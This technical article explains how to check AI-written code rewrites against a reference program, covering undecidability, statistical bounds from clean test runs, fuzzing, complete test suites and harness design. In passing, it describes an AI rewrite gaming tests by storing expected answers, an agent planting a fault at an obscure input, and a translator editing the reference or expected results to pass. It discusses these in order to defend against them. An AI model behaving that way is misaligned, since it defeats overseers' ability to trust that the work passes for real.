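# Equivalence checking of machine-written rewrites against a reference implementation

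## What is compared: the reference, the rewrite and their observable behaviour

Equivalence checking means finding out, by testing or by proof, whether two programs behave the same. Chip designers routinely use it to confirm that the circuit they send to manufacture still computes what the original design description computes. Software engineers now have AI systems rewrite existing programs in a new language or style, often to get rid of memory errors or slow tools, and they need equivalence checking to find out whether the new program still does what the old one did. The old program is the reference, whose behaviour defines what is correct, and the new one is the rewrite.

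Someone who ports a program by hand has to read nearly every line of it, but someone who uses an AI system does not have to. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he had the AI model Claude port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days, and he asks how anyone reviews a change that adds a million lines. His answer starts with a test suite that does not depend on the language of the program under test. Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, argues more generally in *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* that the old code serves as the specification and the tests as a "built-in referee", so an agent can work for days without a person judging the quality. The company has an interest in that claim, but the reasoning holds, because comparing two outputs takes far less judgement than comparing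 an output with somebody's intention.

### Kinds of reference

A reference can be a legacy program, a short executable specification or a collection of recorded outputs. These differ in how many inputs they cover and who wrote them.

A legacy program that still runs gives a result for any input, including inputs its developers did not anticipate. When Anthropic ported one Python program to TypeScript, a script ran seven real-world scenarios through both versions and compared the results. The engineer in charge treated any change in behaviour as a bug. This method requires running the old program, but Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* that it may depend on an environment that is obsolete, under licence, unavailable or unsafe.

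An executable specification is a specification that can be run, usually short and written for clarity rather than speed. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026) uses one as its reference, in the form of an interpreter. The interpreter must give byte-identical output for identical input on every machine, and it must reject any program that uses a construct it does not support and name that construct. Both conditions are worth requiring of any executable specification, because without the first a difference might come from the reference itself, and without the second a gap in the specification could pass for agreement. The weakness of this kind of reference is that somebody has to write it and may make mistakes.

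A recorded output pairs an input with the result someone expects for it. The assertions in an ordinary test suite, including Bun's, are recorded outputs. They remain usable when the old program no longer runs, but they cover only the recorded inputs and may disagree with the program they describe. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, found such disagreements in AdaTrans, a translator that repairs its Rust by comparing it with expected outputs. For 7 of 100 programming problems, the original C does not produce the recorded outputs. Three of the faulty translations match the recorded outputs but not the C. Hassnain counts them as faulty because he takes the C as the reference; if the recorded outputs were the reference, the C would be at fault.

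### Equivalence on a domain

Write *R* for the reference and *W* for the rewrite. The two are equivalent when

for all *x* in *D*: obs(*R*(*x*)) = obs(*W*(*x*))

Here *D* is the domain, the set of inputs the claim covers, and obs is the observable behaviour, the outputs and effects that the check compares. An input in *D* on which the two sides differ is a divergence, and a single divergence refutes the claim. An input may have to include more than the arguments, because a program that reads a configuration file or the clock depends on those too. Kachroo and colleagues therefore add two items to the statement, the assumptions about libraries, files and other outside dependencies, and the rule for runs that time out. They also require the person making the comparison to fix all of this beforehand, so that nobody can change the definitions to exclude a divergence after seeing it.

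Someone has to choose *D* and obs, since the program doesn't specify them. *Endogenous Interpretation* (2026) makes this point about compilers, which preserve a chosen set of observable traces but can change intermediate states, evaluation order and memory layout without being considered broken. The C standard sets a low minimum for what an implementation has to preserve. According to *5.1.2.3 Program execution*, the data in files when the program ends must match what the standard's abstract machine would have written, and there are further requirements for interactive devices and memory declared volatile. The return value of a function inside the program is observable in the standard's sense only if it eventually affects something covered by these requirements.

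Checking a single function requires a definition of "observable" that suits functions. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) first defines equivalence as returning identical results for every input, then strengthens this to contextual equivalence, which requires that no surrounding program behaves differently when the new function replaces the old one. The two definitions agree for a function that only reads its arguments and returns a number, but if the function also changes a global variable, a check that compares only return values will miss differences in that variable. Choosing what to observe is harder still for programs that run several processes at once. The textbook *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) adopts input-output behaviour as its basic observable but notes that other choices are possible for concurrent processes.

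Hassnain compares a function's return value, a program's printed output, exit code, error messages and written files, and a library's sequence of results and callbacks. In four of the systems he lets floating-point numbers differ by about one part in a million. He records a difference that appears only in the error messages but does not call it a defect. Each of these choices makes some translations count as equivalent that would otherwise count as different. The choice of test inputs has the same effect. He tested one group of integer functions on arguments from 0 to 512, and left six more functions out of his count because they diverge only on negative or larger numbers, though someone who calls them with negative numbers would want them counted.

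### Packing four bytes

A small C function from the same study shows all of this at work. It takes four bytes, each a number from 0 to 255, and packs them into one 32-bit number:

`o1 | (o2 << 8) | (o3 << 16) | (o4 << 24)`

The operator `<<` shifts the bits of a number to the left, which multiplies it by a power of two, and `|` merges the bits. Because the four shifted bytes occupy separate positions, merging them is the same as adding them, and the result is

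*R* = o1 + 256·o2 + 65,536·o3 + 16,777,216·o4.

FLOURINE, a system that translates C to Rust with a language model, released a Rust version that goes wrong in the order of two steps. C widens a byte to a full-size integer before shifting it, without any sign of this in the source text. Rust requires the programmer to write the widening out, and the translation does so only after the shift, as in `o2.wrapping_shl(8) as u32`. A byte has eight bits, so a shift by 8 would push all of them out, and Rust's `wrapping_shl` avoids that by reducing the shift count. docs.rs' *Trait num::traits::WrappingShl* gives the rule: the operation drops the part of the count that would exceed the width of the type, so that a 16-bit 1 shifted by 16 is still 1. For a byte, the counts 8, 16 and 24 all reduce to zero. The shifts do nothing, and the function adds up the bytes:

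*W* = o1 + o2 + o3 + o4.

For the input (24, 211, 56, 46) the C returns 775,475,992 and the Rust returns 337. (FLOURINE's own log rejects this file, although the release ships it as a success.)

Subtracting one formula from the other shows where the two agree:

*R* − *W* = 255·o2 + 65,535·o3 + 16,777,215·o4.

No term can be negative, so the difference is zero only when o2, o3 and o4 are all zero. Since o1 can take any of its 256 values, the difference is zero for 256 of the 4,294,967,296 possible inputs, or one in 16,777,216.

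| Input (o1, o2, o3, o4) | C | Released Rust | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (24, 0, 0, 0) | 24 | 24 | agree |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 256 | 1 | divergence |
| (24, 211, 56, 46) | 775,475,992 | 337 | divergence |
| (0, 0, 0, 127) | 2,130,706,432 | 127 | divergence |
| (0, 0, 0, 128) | undefined | 128 | depends on the reference |

These functions can still be truthfully called equivalent if *D* or obs is restricted enough. They agree on all of *D* if it contains only inputs whose last three bytes are zero. They also agree on every input if obs records only whether the function returned without crashing. A test suite that happens to vary only o1 uses the narrow domain, and a test script that checks only whether the program finished uses the weak obs.

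### Undefined behaviour and the sign bit

The last row of the table follows from how C widens a byte. The result is an `int`, a signed integer, which on ordinary machines has 32 bits and a largest value of 2,147,483,647. Its topmost bit marks the sign. Shifting 127 left by 24 places gives 2,130,706,432, which fits, but shifting 128 moves a 1 into the sign bit and would give 2,147,483,648, which is one too large. The C standard sets no requirement for what a program does in that case.

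Operations of that sort have undefined behaviour, so no result they produce counts as wrong. SEI's *CC. Undefined Behavior* reproduces the standard's list, which includes dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array and using an object after its lifetime has ended. Item 49 is the signed left shift whose result does not fit. GNU's *13.2.1 Basics of Integer Overflow* warns that after a signed overflow a program may do anything, including crash or overrun a buffer.

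For years, compilers have handled this shift in a way that the C standard does not define. Regehr, in *This Is Not a Defect*, observes that code that swaps bytes with an expression like `c<<24` most likely has no meaning under the standard, but every compiler he knows of does what the programmer expects. Ballman (2014), in *Issue 0463*, asked the C committee to define the operation as C++ had done. The committee replied that the rule was not a defect and that it would consider the change for the next revision. In March 2026, Uecker (2026), in *Ghosts and Demons*, still listed the signed left shift among the undefined operations, with a plan to make it trap at run time, which would halt the program.

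For the half of the inputs where o4 is 128 or more, the correct result depends on what counts as the reference. If it is the C source as the standard defines it, the shift is undefined for these inputs, so the released Rust is not wrong whatever it returns. If it is the compiled program that people use, the correct answer for (0, 0, 0, 128) is 2,147,483,648 and the Rust is wrong. Hassnain cautiously counts a divergence only where the C runs cleanly under tools that detect undefined operations, gives the same results at three optimisation levels, and does not depend on whether the compiler treats characters as signed. This rule protects translators from unfair blame and still catches the defect here, which is just as plain on the other half of the inputs. But it would miss a rewrite that went wrong only for large o4. An owner who cares about those inputs can first repair the reference by converting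 o4 to an unsigned 32-bit integer before the shift. The expression then has a defined value for every byte, and *D* can be the full set of inputs.

### Refinement

Undefined behaviour is one reason why strict equivalence is often the wrong requirement. Another is that a reference may leave a choice open. The C standard does not specify which numbers the library function `rand()` produces, so a rewrite that draws a different random sequence does not violate the standard. Refinement is the weaker relation that fits both cases. It requires every behaviour of the rewrite to be one that the reference allows, and where the reference has undefined behaviour, it allows everything. If the reference allows exactly one behaviour for each input in *D*, refinement and equivalence are the same.

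Some definitions still constrain what a program does before an undefined operation. *Combining Small-Step and Big-Step Semantics to Verify Loop Optimizations* (2026) defines refinement so that the new program must produce the same observable trace up to the point where the undefined operation occurs. If the original prints a heading and then divides by zero, the new program must still print the heading. The C++ standard's text in *4 General principles [intro]* is similar, and permits arbitrary additional behaviour only afterwards. According to the GNU manual, however, misbehaviour can come before the overflow that causes it. A check that runs a compiled C program as its reference therefore cannot rely on the heading being printed, and discarding the whole run is safer than keeping its first part.

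The difference between the two relations also appears in formal proofs. *DeCompCert* (2026) reconstructs C from machine code and proves that the machine code preserves every defined behaviour of the reconstructed C. This guarantee is one-way, so exact equivalence requires a separate proof that the C program is safe, meaning that it never has undefined behaviour.

### What a reference settles

Suppose a programmer asks for new code that will "pack four bytes into a 32-bit number". The request does not specify the byte order. For the example input, putting o1 in the lowest byte gives 775,475,992 and putting it in the highest gives 416,495,662, and both results satisfy the request. A reviewer would have to find out which order the programmer meant. If the C function is the reference, the order is already fixed, because the function puts o1 in the lowest byte. Old programs contain thousands of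 such decisions about rounding, sorting, empty input and error codes, most of which nobody wrote down anywhere else. Having these decisions in the reference is the main advantage of checking a rewrite over checking new code against a prose request.

This advantage is limited to behaviour the reference already has. If the rewrite adds a feature, the comparison can show at most that the feature is new. Kachroo and colleagues call such a case an extension candidate and note that equivalence alone cannot establish whether the extension is desirable. That requires a statement of intent, tests or a person's judgement.

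People often commission a rewrite because they dislike something the old program does. Sumner wanted to be rid of a long series of crashes and memory leaks in Bun, including several cases in which it used memory after freeing it. No one wants the new program to reproduce these faults, so the inputs that trigger them either fall outside *D* or count as intended changes. Comparison with the old program therefore cannot show that the new one handles those inputs properly. That evidence has to come from other sources, such as the Rust compiler, which rejects the use of freed memory in the part of the language called safe Rust.

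## What theory says a passed check can establish

Anyone can confirm a divergence by rerunning the input that produced it. A pass is harder to interpret, because the claim of equivalence covers every input in *D* and a test run covers only some of them. What a pass establishes depends on how those inputs were chosen and on what the tester can safely assume about the rewrite.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

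No procedure can take any two programs and always answer correctly whether they are equivalent. The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure decides, for every program *P* and input *x*, whether *P* eventually stops on *x*. Suppose someone had a procedure that decides equivalence. Given *P* and *x*, write two small programs:

- *A* ignores its input and returns 0.
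- *B* ignores its input, runs *P* on *x*, throws the result away and returns 0.

If *P* stops on *x*, then *B* returns 0 for every input, just as *A* does. If *P* runs forever, *B* never returns, so the two differ. Deciding whether *A* and *B* are equivalent would therefore decide whether *P* stops on *x*, so the supposed procedure cannot exist.

Rice's theorem generalises this result to every property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. "Computes the same function as this reference" is such a property, so equivalence remains undecidable even when the reference is fixed in advance. Even the much narrower question of whether any input reaches a given piece of code is undecidable in general, as Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) note in *Reachable Coverage*, so a harness cannot always distinguish a dead branch from an untested one.

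The theorem still allows a proof for a particular pair of programs. A verifier can be right every time it returns an answer, provided that it sometimes stops without one.

### Decidable cases

If *D* is finite and both programs stop on every input in it, a harness can run both programs on every input and compare the outputs. The byte-packing function has 4,294,967,296 inputs, which would take about 72 minutes at a million comparisons a second. Once the owner has repaired the undefined shift, finding no mismatch proves that the programs are equivalent on *D*. This approach is impractical for a function of one 64-bit number, which would take about 585,000 years at the same rate.

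Equivalence is also decidable for code without loops that works on fixed-width integers. Each output bit is a Boolean formula over the input bits, so a solver can search for an input that makes the two programs' outputs differ. It can often do this without trying the inputs one by one, but the worst case still takes exponential time.

The equivalence of two finite-state machines is decidable when both can be inspected. A checker starts both machines in their initial states, feeds them the same inputs and follows every pair of states they can reach together. The machines are equivalent if their outputs match in every pair reached. A machine with 20 states and one with 30 have at most 600 such pairs. Every real computer is technically a finite-state machine too, but one kilobyte of memory already has 2^8192 possible contents, which is too many to follow one by one.

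### What clean runs rule out

Most rewrites are too large for these methods, so people test them on a sample. Let *p* be the probability that an input drawn from the test distribution produces a divergence. One run misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent runs all miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one divergence is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Now suppose that all *n* runs were clean. To bound *p* with 95% confidence, rule out every value of *p* for which so clean a result would have had less than a 5% chance. The boundary lies where

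(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For 99% confidence the numerator rises to 4.6. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) uses the same approximation for the chance that one of *K* equally common species never turns up in *n* draws.

The 95% describes the method, which gives a clean result less than one time in twenty when *p* is above the bound. It is not the probability that this particular rewrite is good, because that also depends on how often such rewrites are faulty to begin with.

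The rule's usefulness varies greatly with the fault. The faulty packing function agrees with the C on only 256 of its inputs, so a uniformly random input has a 1 in 16,777,216 chance of missing the fault. If the harness discards the half of the inputs on which the C is undefined, that chance rises to only 1 in 8,388,608, so one run is still enough in practice.

If a rewrite has passed 200 million independent runs, the bound on its error rate is 3/200,000,000, or 1.5 in 100 million. A service that answers a billion requests a day from the same distribution could still give 15 wrong answers a day.

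Finally, suppose the rewrite is wrong at a single 64-bit value. Then *p* is 1/2^64, about 5.4 × 10^−20, and 200 million runs have about a 1 in 100 billion chance of hitting that value. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 1.7 million years at a million runs a second. The bound still holds, since *p* is far below 1.5 in 100 million, but it doesn't exclude the fault. Such faults can arise by accident. For example, the most negative 64-bit integer has no positive counterpart, so code that negates its argument may fail only there. Good input generators deliberately include such boundary values, but a person or agent placing a fault on purpose could choose a less obvious one.

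### The distribution and the repair loop

The bound applies only to the distribution the harness sampled. Hassnain re-tested a Rust version of the compressor Zopfli produced by Syzygy, another translator based on a language model. Given an empty input, the C version writes a final block but the Rust version writes nothing. Syzygy's developers report that their translation passed a million random inputs, each between 10 and 10 million characters long. If those runs were independent, at most about 3 in a million inputs of that kind diverge, which may well be true. But that distribution never produces an empty input, so a billion more runs would not have found the fault. A compressor in ordinary use will eventually be given an empty file.

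The inputs must also be independent of the code. If an AI system repairs its rewrite until it passes a fixed set of a million inputs, the pass doesn't bound the error rate on other inputs. In the extreme case, the program could store the million expected answers and be wrong everywhere else. The 3/*n* rule applies only if the test inputs are drawn afresh after the last repair.

Even with fresh inputs, a passed check is weaker evidence if the agent gets many attempts. If each version it submits has *p* exactly at the bound, each has a 5% chance of passing. After 14 attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is above one half. A harness that accepts the first version to pass should therefore require more runs as the number of attempts grows.

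### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Many differential fuzzers do not draw their inputs independently, so the formula (1 − *p*)^*n* does not apply to them. A coverage-guided fuzzer (often called a greybox fuzzer), for example, records which parts of the program each input executes, keeps the inputs that reach new parts, and alters them to make later inputs.

Suppose again that the fault occurs at a single 64-bit value, and that the code compares that value one byte at a time, with a branch after each byte. A blind generator has to guess all eight bytes at once. A guided fuzzer that gets the first byte right reaches a new branch, keeps that input and needs only the next byte, so it can find the fault after thousands of runs instead of 10^19. If the code compares all 64 bits in one step, there are no intermediate branches to guide the fuzzer, so guidance helps little. The number of runs alone is not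 enough to determine which case applies.

Klaus (2026), in *Hardening Linux's C Code*, reports zero divergences in 54,019 executions of a Rust rewrite of a Linux video parser, with 93% of the program's edges (the jumps between blocks of code) covered. If the inputs had been drawn independently, this would put the divergence rate below about 1 in 18,000 with 95% confidence. They probably weren't, because the fuzzer was built with LibAFL, a toolkit normally used for guided fuzzing, which chooses new inputs based on earlier runs. Klaus sensibly doesn't claim such a bound, calling the result "empirical confidence" and saying that a proof is needed to establish equivalence for every input.

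Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, find that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing systematically and substantially understate the risk that remains in a guided campaign, a problem they call adaptive bias. An engineer who stops when such an estimate looks acceptable might need to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk.

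### Estimating residual risk from rare behaviours

A fuzzing campaign shows how often the program did something new, as well as how many runs were clean. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compares this to the way ecologists estimate how many species in a forest they have not yet seen. Each test input is like a sampled animal, and its species is some feature of the run, such as the path through the code. The discovery probability is the chance that the next input belongs to an unseen species.

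The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next input belongs to an unseen species is *f*₁/*n*, where *f*₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in a sample of *n* inputs. The estimate comes from treating each input in turn as the next draw after all the others. Its species would be new exactly when no other input belongs to it, which is true for *f*₁ of the *n* inputs.

To apply the method to a rewrite, we can define an input's species as the combination of the path it takes through the reference, the path it takes through the rewrite, and whether the outputs agree. If no tested input has diverged, every diverging input belongs to an unseen species, so the discovery probability is an upper bound on *p*. Böhme gives the same argument for errors in a single program.

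In his main example, the guided fuzzer AFL ran on an image library for a week. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred once, which gives an estimate of 447/63,600,000, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours the estimate had fallen to about 8 in ten million. For independent draws, the 3/*n* rule gives a much tighter bound on *p*, about 5 in 100 million at 12 hours. The species count is still useful because it shows that the campaign was then finding a new path about every 142,000 inputs, and that stopping would have left behaviour untested.

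The method rests on four assumptions:

- The probability of each species stays roughly constant during the campaign.
- The claim covers only inputs that the fuzzer is able to generate.
- The same input always produces the same behaviour.
- The harness recognises an error (here, a divergence) when one occurs.

AFL violates the first assumption. Böhme argues that the bias shrinks as discoveries become rarer, and his tests on six programs show estimates improving with time, but his own example suggests some caution. The counts he prints imply an estimated total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24, yet AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week.

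These estimates can be far off. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, point out that when one run covers many blocks of code, *f*₁/*n* measures the expected number of new blocks, which can exceed 1. They instead count the runs that contain at least one block no other run covered, which cuts the median error to a fifth. On four programs with known crashes, their improved estimate still erred on the safe side, overstating the risk of a crash by a factor of roughly 40 to 350. In guided campaigns, however, one existing estimator put the discovery probability at least a hundred times too low on all eight programs tested, while two others were on average well over ten times too high.

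For a rewrite, it makes sense to search for divergences with guided fuzzing, then estimate the probability of a divergence using a separate batch of inputs drawn from a fixed distribution. Böhme's framework allows that distribution to match the inputs users send.

### Complete test suites

Passing a finite set of tests can prove that a rewrite is equivalent to its reference if the rewrite is also assumed to have no more than a known number of states. The theory concerns finite-state machines that respond to each input with an output and a move to the next state. *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) calls a suite *m*-complete if every machine with at most *m* states that is not equivalent to the reference fails at least one of its tests.

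Chow's W-method constructs such a suite. In the notation of *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024), it is

*T* = *P* · *I*^(≤*k*+1) · *W*.

*P* is a set of input sequences that reach every state of the reference. *I*^(≤*k*+1) contains every sequence of at most *k* + 1 inputs, where *k* is the number of extra states the rewrite may have. *W* is a set of input sequences whose outputs distinguish any two states of the reference. Each test joins one sequence from each set and runs the result from a fresh start.

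Take a lamp with two inputs. "Press" switches it on or off and always returns "ok", and "look" returns 0 if the lamp is off and 1 if it is on. Then *P* consists of the empty sequence and a single press, and *W* consists of a single look. With no extra states allowed, the method gives five tests:

| Test | Last output |
|---|---|
| look | 0 |
| look, look | 0 |
| press, look | 1 |
| press, look, look | 1 |
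| press, press, look | 0 |

Suppose a rewrite has at most two states and passes every test. The first and third tests show that it has an "off" state and an "on" state, so these are its only states. The remaining tests show where each input leads from each state. Together, the tests determine the machine's full behavior, so the rewrite is equivalent to the reference for input sequences of any length.

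A rewrite with three states can pass all five tests and still be wrong. For example, the second press might lead to a broken state in which the lamp stays off. The sequence press, press, press, look then returns 0 instead of 1. Allowing for one extra state (*k* = 1) adds this sequence to the suite and catches the fault, but the suite grows quickly with *k*. If each input is a byte, every extra state multiplies the number of tests by about 256.

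No finite suite works against machines of every size. A rewrite that counts its inputs and first fails at step 1,001 will pass any suite whose longest test has 1,000 steps. The W-method also depends on choosing *W* correctly. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) shows that for some classes of system, the W-method and two related methods miss faults unless the sequences in *W* meet a stricter condition than usual.

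Someone who has not read a rewrite can rarely justify a limit on its number of states. A single 32-bit counter can multiply that number by four billion, and an AI system may add a cache or a reused buffer that the old program never had. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) uses a weaker assumption, that every state of the implementation can be reached by a sequence in *P* followed by at most *k* inputs, however many states there are. A counter that fails after a billion calls violates this assumption too.

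A tool can sometimes establish the missing assumption by checking that a function stores nothing between calls. Such a function is a machine with one state, so the only remaining difficulty is the number of inputs to check. Checking them all takes 72 minutes for the packing function.

### From checked parts to a whole program

Many translators work function by function because small parts are easier to check than large programs. In *Scalable Validated Code Translation of Entire Projects Using Large Language Models*, Zhang, David and colleagues translate Go projects of up to 9,700 lines and 780 functions to Rust. On average, 73% of the functions pass a check that their inputs and outputs match. Whether these passes establish that the whole program is equivalent depends on what each check compared.

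If a function and its rewrite are contextually equivalent, meaning that swapping one for the other doesn't change the behaviour of any surrounding program, then replacing the function leaves the whole program's behaviour unchanged. Every function can be replaced this way in turn, and the fully rewritten program will still be equivalent to the original. Matching return values are enough to justify a replacement only if the function affects the rest of the program through its return value alone and its callers pass only inputs from the domain that the check covered.

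Shared state breaks the first condition. In the file utility `tail`, the option `-c 3` prints the last three bytes of a file. Hassnain found that the translator C2SaferRust produced a version that reads the option into a new local variable and never sets the global variable that the rest of the program relies on. As a result, the translated program prints three lines instead of three bytes.

When a certain option is set, a C library for reading comma-separated files reports an empty field as a null pointer and a quoted empty field as an empty string. A translation by the system RustAssure reports both as an empty string, so a caller can no longer distinguish `a,,b` from `a,"",b`. This affects only callers that treat the two differently. RustAssure's check of individual functions could not have caught the error, because it replaces calls through function pointers with stubs, and the library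 delivers each field through such a call.

When the evidence for each part is statistical, the risks add up. Suppose 200 million clean tests bound a function's error probability *p* at 1.5 in 100 million, and one run of the program calls the function a million times. If those calls follow the tested distribution, the chance of at least one wrong result in that run could be as high as 1.5%. For a hundred functions, 95% confidence that all the bounds hold requires raising each one from 3/*n* to about 7.6/*n*, where *n* is the number of clean tests per function.

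All the parts also share the underlying system they run on. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes a compression library written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, with a theorem that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte restores the original. In 105 million fuzzing runs, an AI agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it did find a heap buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program depends on.

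## How a differential testing harness is built

Compiler developers used differential testing long before anyone applied it to machine-written rewrites. William McKeeman of Digital Equipment Corporation described the method in a 1998 paper, *Differential Testing for Software*. The tester generates random C programs, gives each one to several compilers, and investigates whenever the results differ or a compiler crashes. Nobody has to work out beforehand what a random program should print. In 2011 Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr presented Csmith, which generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour, so if two compilers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The four researchers used it to report more than 325 bugs to compiler developers.

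When compilers disagree, someone still has to find out which one is at fault. With a rewrite, the reference decides. The basic loop is short:

```
compared = 0
while not time_to_stop():
    x = generate_input()
    if reference_is_undefined_on(x):
        continue
    r = run(reference, x)
    w = run(rewrite, x)
    compared = compared + 1
    if normalise(r) != normalise(w):
        save(shrink(x))
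report(compared, saved inputs)
```

The harness has to report the number of comparisons as well as the divergences. If a mistake in the generator makes every input undefined, the loop compares nothing and so finds no divergences. A comparison count of zero shows that this is a vacuous pass. Most of the work of building a harness goes into the functions this loop calls.

### Choosing the boundary

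The harness has to feed inputs in and read results out somewhere, and everything behind that boundary is hidden from it.

| Boundary | What the harness can compare | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Return value, changed arguments, global variables | Faults in how functions work together |
| Library interface | Results and callbacks over a sequence of calls | Faults that depend on how a particular program uses the library |
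| Process | Printed output, exit code, written files | Wrong internal state that affects no output during the run |
| Network service | Responses, stored data, messages to other services | Faults that a cache or an automatic retry covers up |

Function tests are fast, often taking microseconds, and they show roughly where a fault is. But they need a matching function in the rewrite for each function in the reference, so they don't work if the AI system has reorganised the program. Process tests still work after a reorganisation because both versions accept the same command line, but starting two processes for every input is much slower. A team can use both, testing functions during the translation and whole programs at the end.

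Libraries are awkward to compare because their interfaces depend on the language. A C function might return a pointer that can be null where the Rust version returns an optional value, so someone has to decide which values correspond. For this reason, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) test only command-line programs in *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation*.

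### Connecting the two programs

For the byte-packing function, the harness can be a small C program that takes four bytes from the input generator and passes them to the C function. It then passes the same bytes to the Rust function through a foreign-function interface, which lets code in one language call code in another, and compares the two 32-bit results.

In *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025) generate harnesses of this kind automatically. Their tool reads the C function's parameters, return type and global variables, then writes code that fills the parameters and global variables with data from a fuzzer, calls both versions and compares the outputs. It also writes the conversions between C and Rust types. They prompt the language model to keep all identifiers unchanged, which makes the later fuzzing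 more likely to work.

The conversions are part of the trusted base, because a mistake in them can hide a fault. For example, a C string ends at the first zero byte, while a Rust string may contain zero bytes. If the harness converts the Rust result to a C string before comparing, it will ignore everything after the first zero byte. The harness can instead convert the values on both sides to a common format such as JSON, but Weiss and colleagues prefer explicit conversions because these give them more control over which values correspond.

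Global variables keep their values between calls in the same process, so the harness has to reset them or start a new process for each input. Otherwise, a divergence may depend on thousands of earlier inputs and be impossible to reproduce from the last one. The harness should also test the build that users will get, because Rust normally halts on integer overflow in a debug build but wraps around in a release build. Hassnain re-ran 88 crashes and wrong outputs in the other kind of build, and two of them, both overflow crashes, disappeared.

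### Generating inputs

The edges of a range are a sensible place to start because many faults occur there. Hassnain's scripts give integer arguments the smallest and largest allowed values, powers of two plus or minus one, and some values in between. For command-line programs, they try each option alone and in pairs on empty, text, binary and large files, with up to 3,000 cases per program.

Suppose the generator gives each argument of the packing function the values 0, 1, 127, 128 and 255, for a total of 5⁴ = 625 inputs. In 250 of these, the last byte is 128 or 255, so the C shift is undefined and the harness discards them. The rewrite diverges from the reference on 370 of the remaining 375 inputs and agrees on the five whose last three bytes are zero. If the generator varies o1 first, those five are the first inputs it produces, so a harness that stopped after five comparisons would accept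 the faulty function.

Random bytes are poor test inputs for programs that read structured text, because the parser rejects almost all of them. A generator that follows the format's grammar produces inputs that get past the parser, but it leaves the handling of malformed text untested. Coverage guidance helps with both kinds of input by keeping those that reach new code. Recorded inputs, such as old test files or saved user requests, contain combinations that someone writing a generator might not think of.

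A harness for a library has to test sequences of calls, because one call can cause an error that only a later call reveals. The C function `buffer_append_n` adds a given number of characters from a string to a buffer, so appending one character of "hello" adds "h". Hassnain found that a Rust version produced by the translator His2Trans ignores the number and adds the whole string. To catch this, a harness has to create a buffer, append to it and then read it back.

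### ACToR: a model that searches for disagreement

A language model can also look for inputs by reading both programs. Li and colleagues do this in ACToR, which sets two agents against each other. (Hassnain re-tested a different translator named ACTOR.) A translator agent first receives the C program and 15 tests and writes Rust that passes them. Then the following steps repeat, normally ten times:

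1. A discriminator agent reads the C and the Rust, writes or adjusts a differential fuzzer, and chooses three inputs on which the outputs differ.
2. A separate program checks that the new tests have the right format, run successfully on the C and expose a mismatch. It also builds the C in two ways and rejects a test if the two builds disagree.
3. The tests join a permanent collection, and the translator repairs the Rust until it passes all of them or runs out of retries.

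In ACToR, the translator may change only the Rust code, and the discriminator may change only the tests. After each iteration, ACToR restores every other file to its earlier state, so the translator can't pass the tests by editing the C program or the expected results.

The clearest evidence for the method comes from six small programs with hand-written tests that neither agent saw. The first translations by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) passed 89.2% of these tests on average, and ten rounds of the loop raised this to 98.2%. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, reached 94.7% by translating once without the loop.

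Li and colleagues also tried replacing the discriminator with an agent that looks for tests that execute more lines of the C program. On 57 Unix utilities, ACToR's translations passed 95.1% of the coverage-seeking agent's tests, while the translations made with that agent passed only 58.4% of ACToR's tests. These figures exaggerate the difference in quality, because each system's translations were run on the other's tests and ACToR's tests are designed to be harder. But they show that executing a line is a weak test of whether its translation is right. On the six small programs, the coverage-seeking agent's tests executed more of the C code than ACToR's did, but the translations made with them still had many more faults that ACToR's tests exposed.

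The fuzzer seems to contribute little. ACToR without the fuzzer passed 71% of the full system's tests, and the full system passed 73% of the tests from the version without the fuzzer. That gap is small enough to be chance, so most of the benefit probably comes from an agent reading the two programs and looking for mistakes.

For each utility, the loop cost about $29 and took about two and a half hours, which makes it practical for programs of a few hundred lines. It requires single-threaded programs that give the same output every time. Because the discriminator picks inputs that fail, its tests are not a random sample and can't be used to estimate an error rate.

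### Clocks, randomness and outside calls

A correct rewrite can still produce different output from the reference if both print the current time, because they read the clock at different moments. Random numbers, network responses and the order in which threads run cause the same problem. Running the reference twice on the same input is a quick way to find such cases. Any difference between the two runs comes from the environment, and the harness has to control the cause before comparing the rewrite with the reference.

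Giving both programs a fixed time and the same random seed is often enough to handle clocks and random numbers. But a shared seed works only if both programs use the same generator and draw numbers in the same order. A rewrite that uses a different library will produce different numbers from the same seed.

Record and replay is a more general way to give both programs the same time, random bytes and database rows. The harness puts a wrapper around every call that leaves the program. While the reference runs, the wrapper performs each call and saves the request and the response. While the rewrite runs, the wrapper looks up each request and returns the saved response without performing the call. The wrapper also saves requests that change something, such as a payment, so that the harness can compare the two programs' requests without paying twice.

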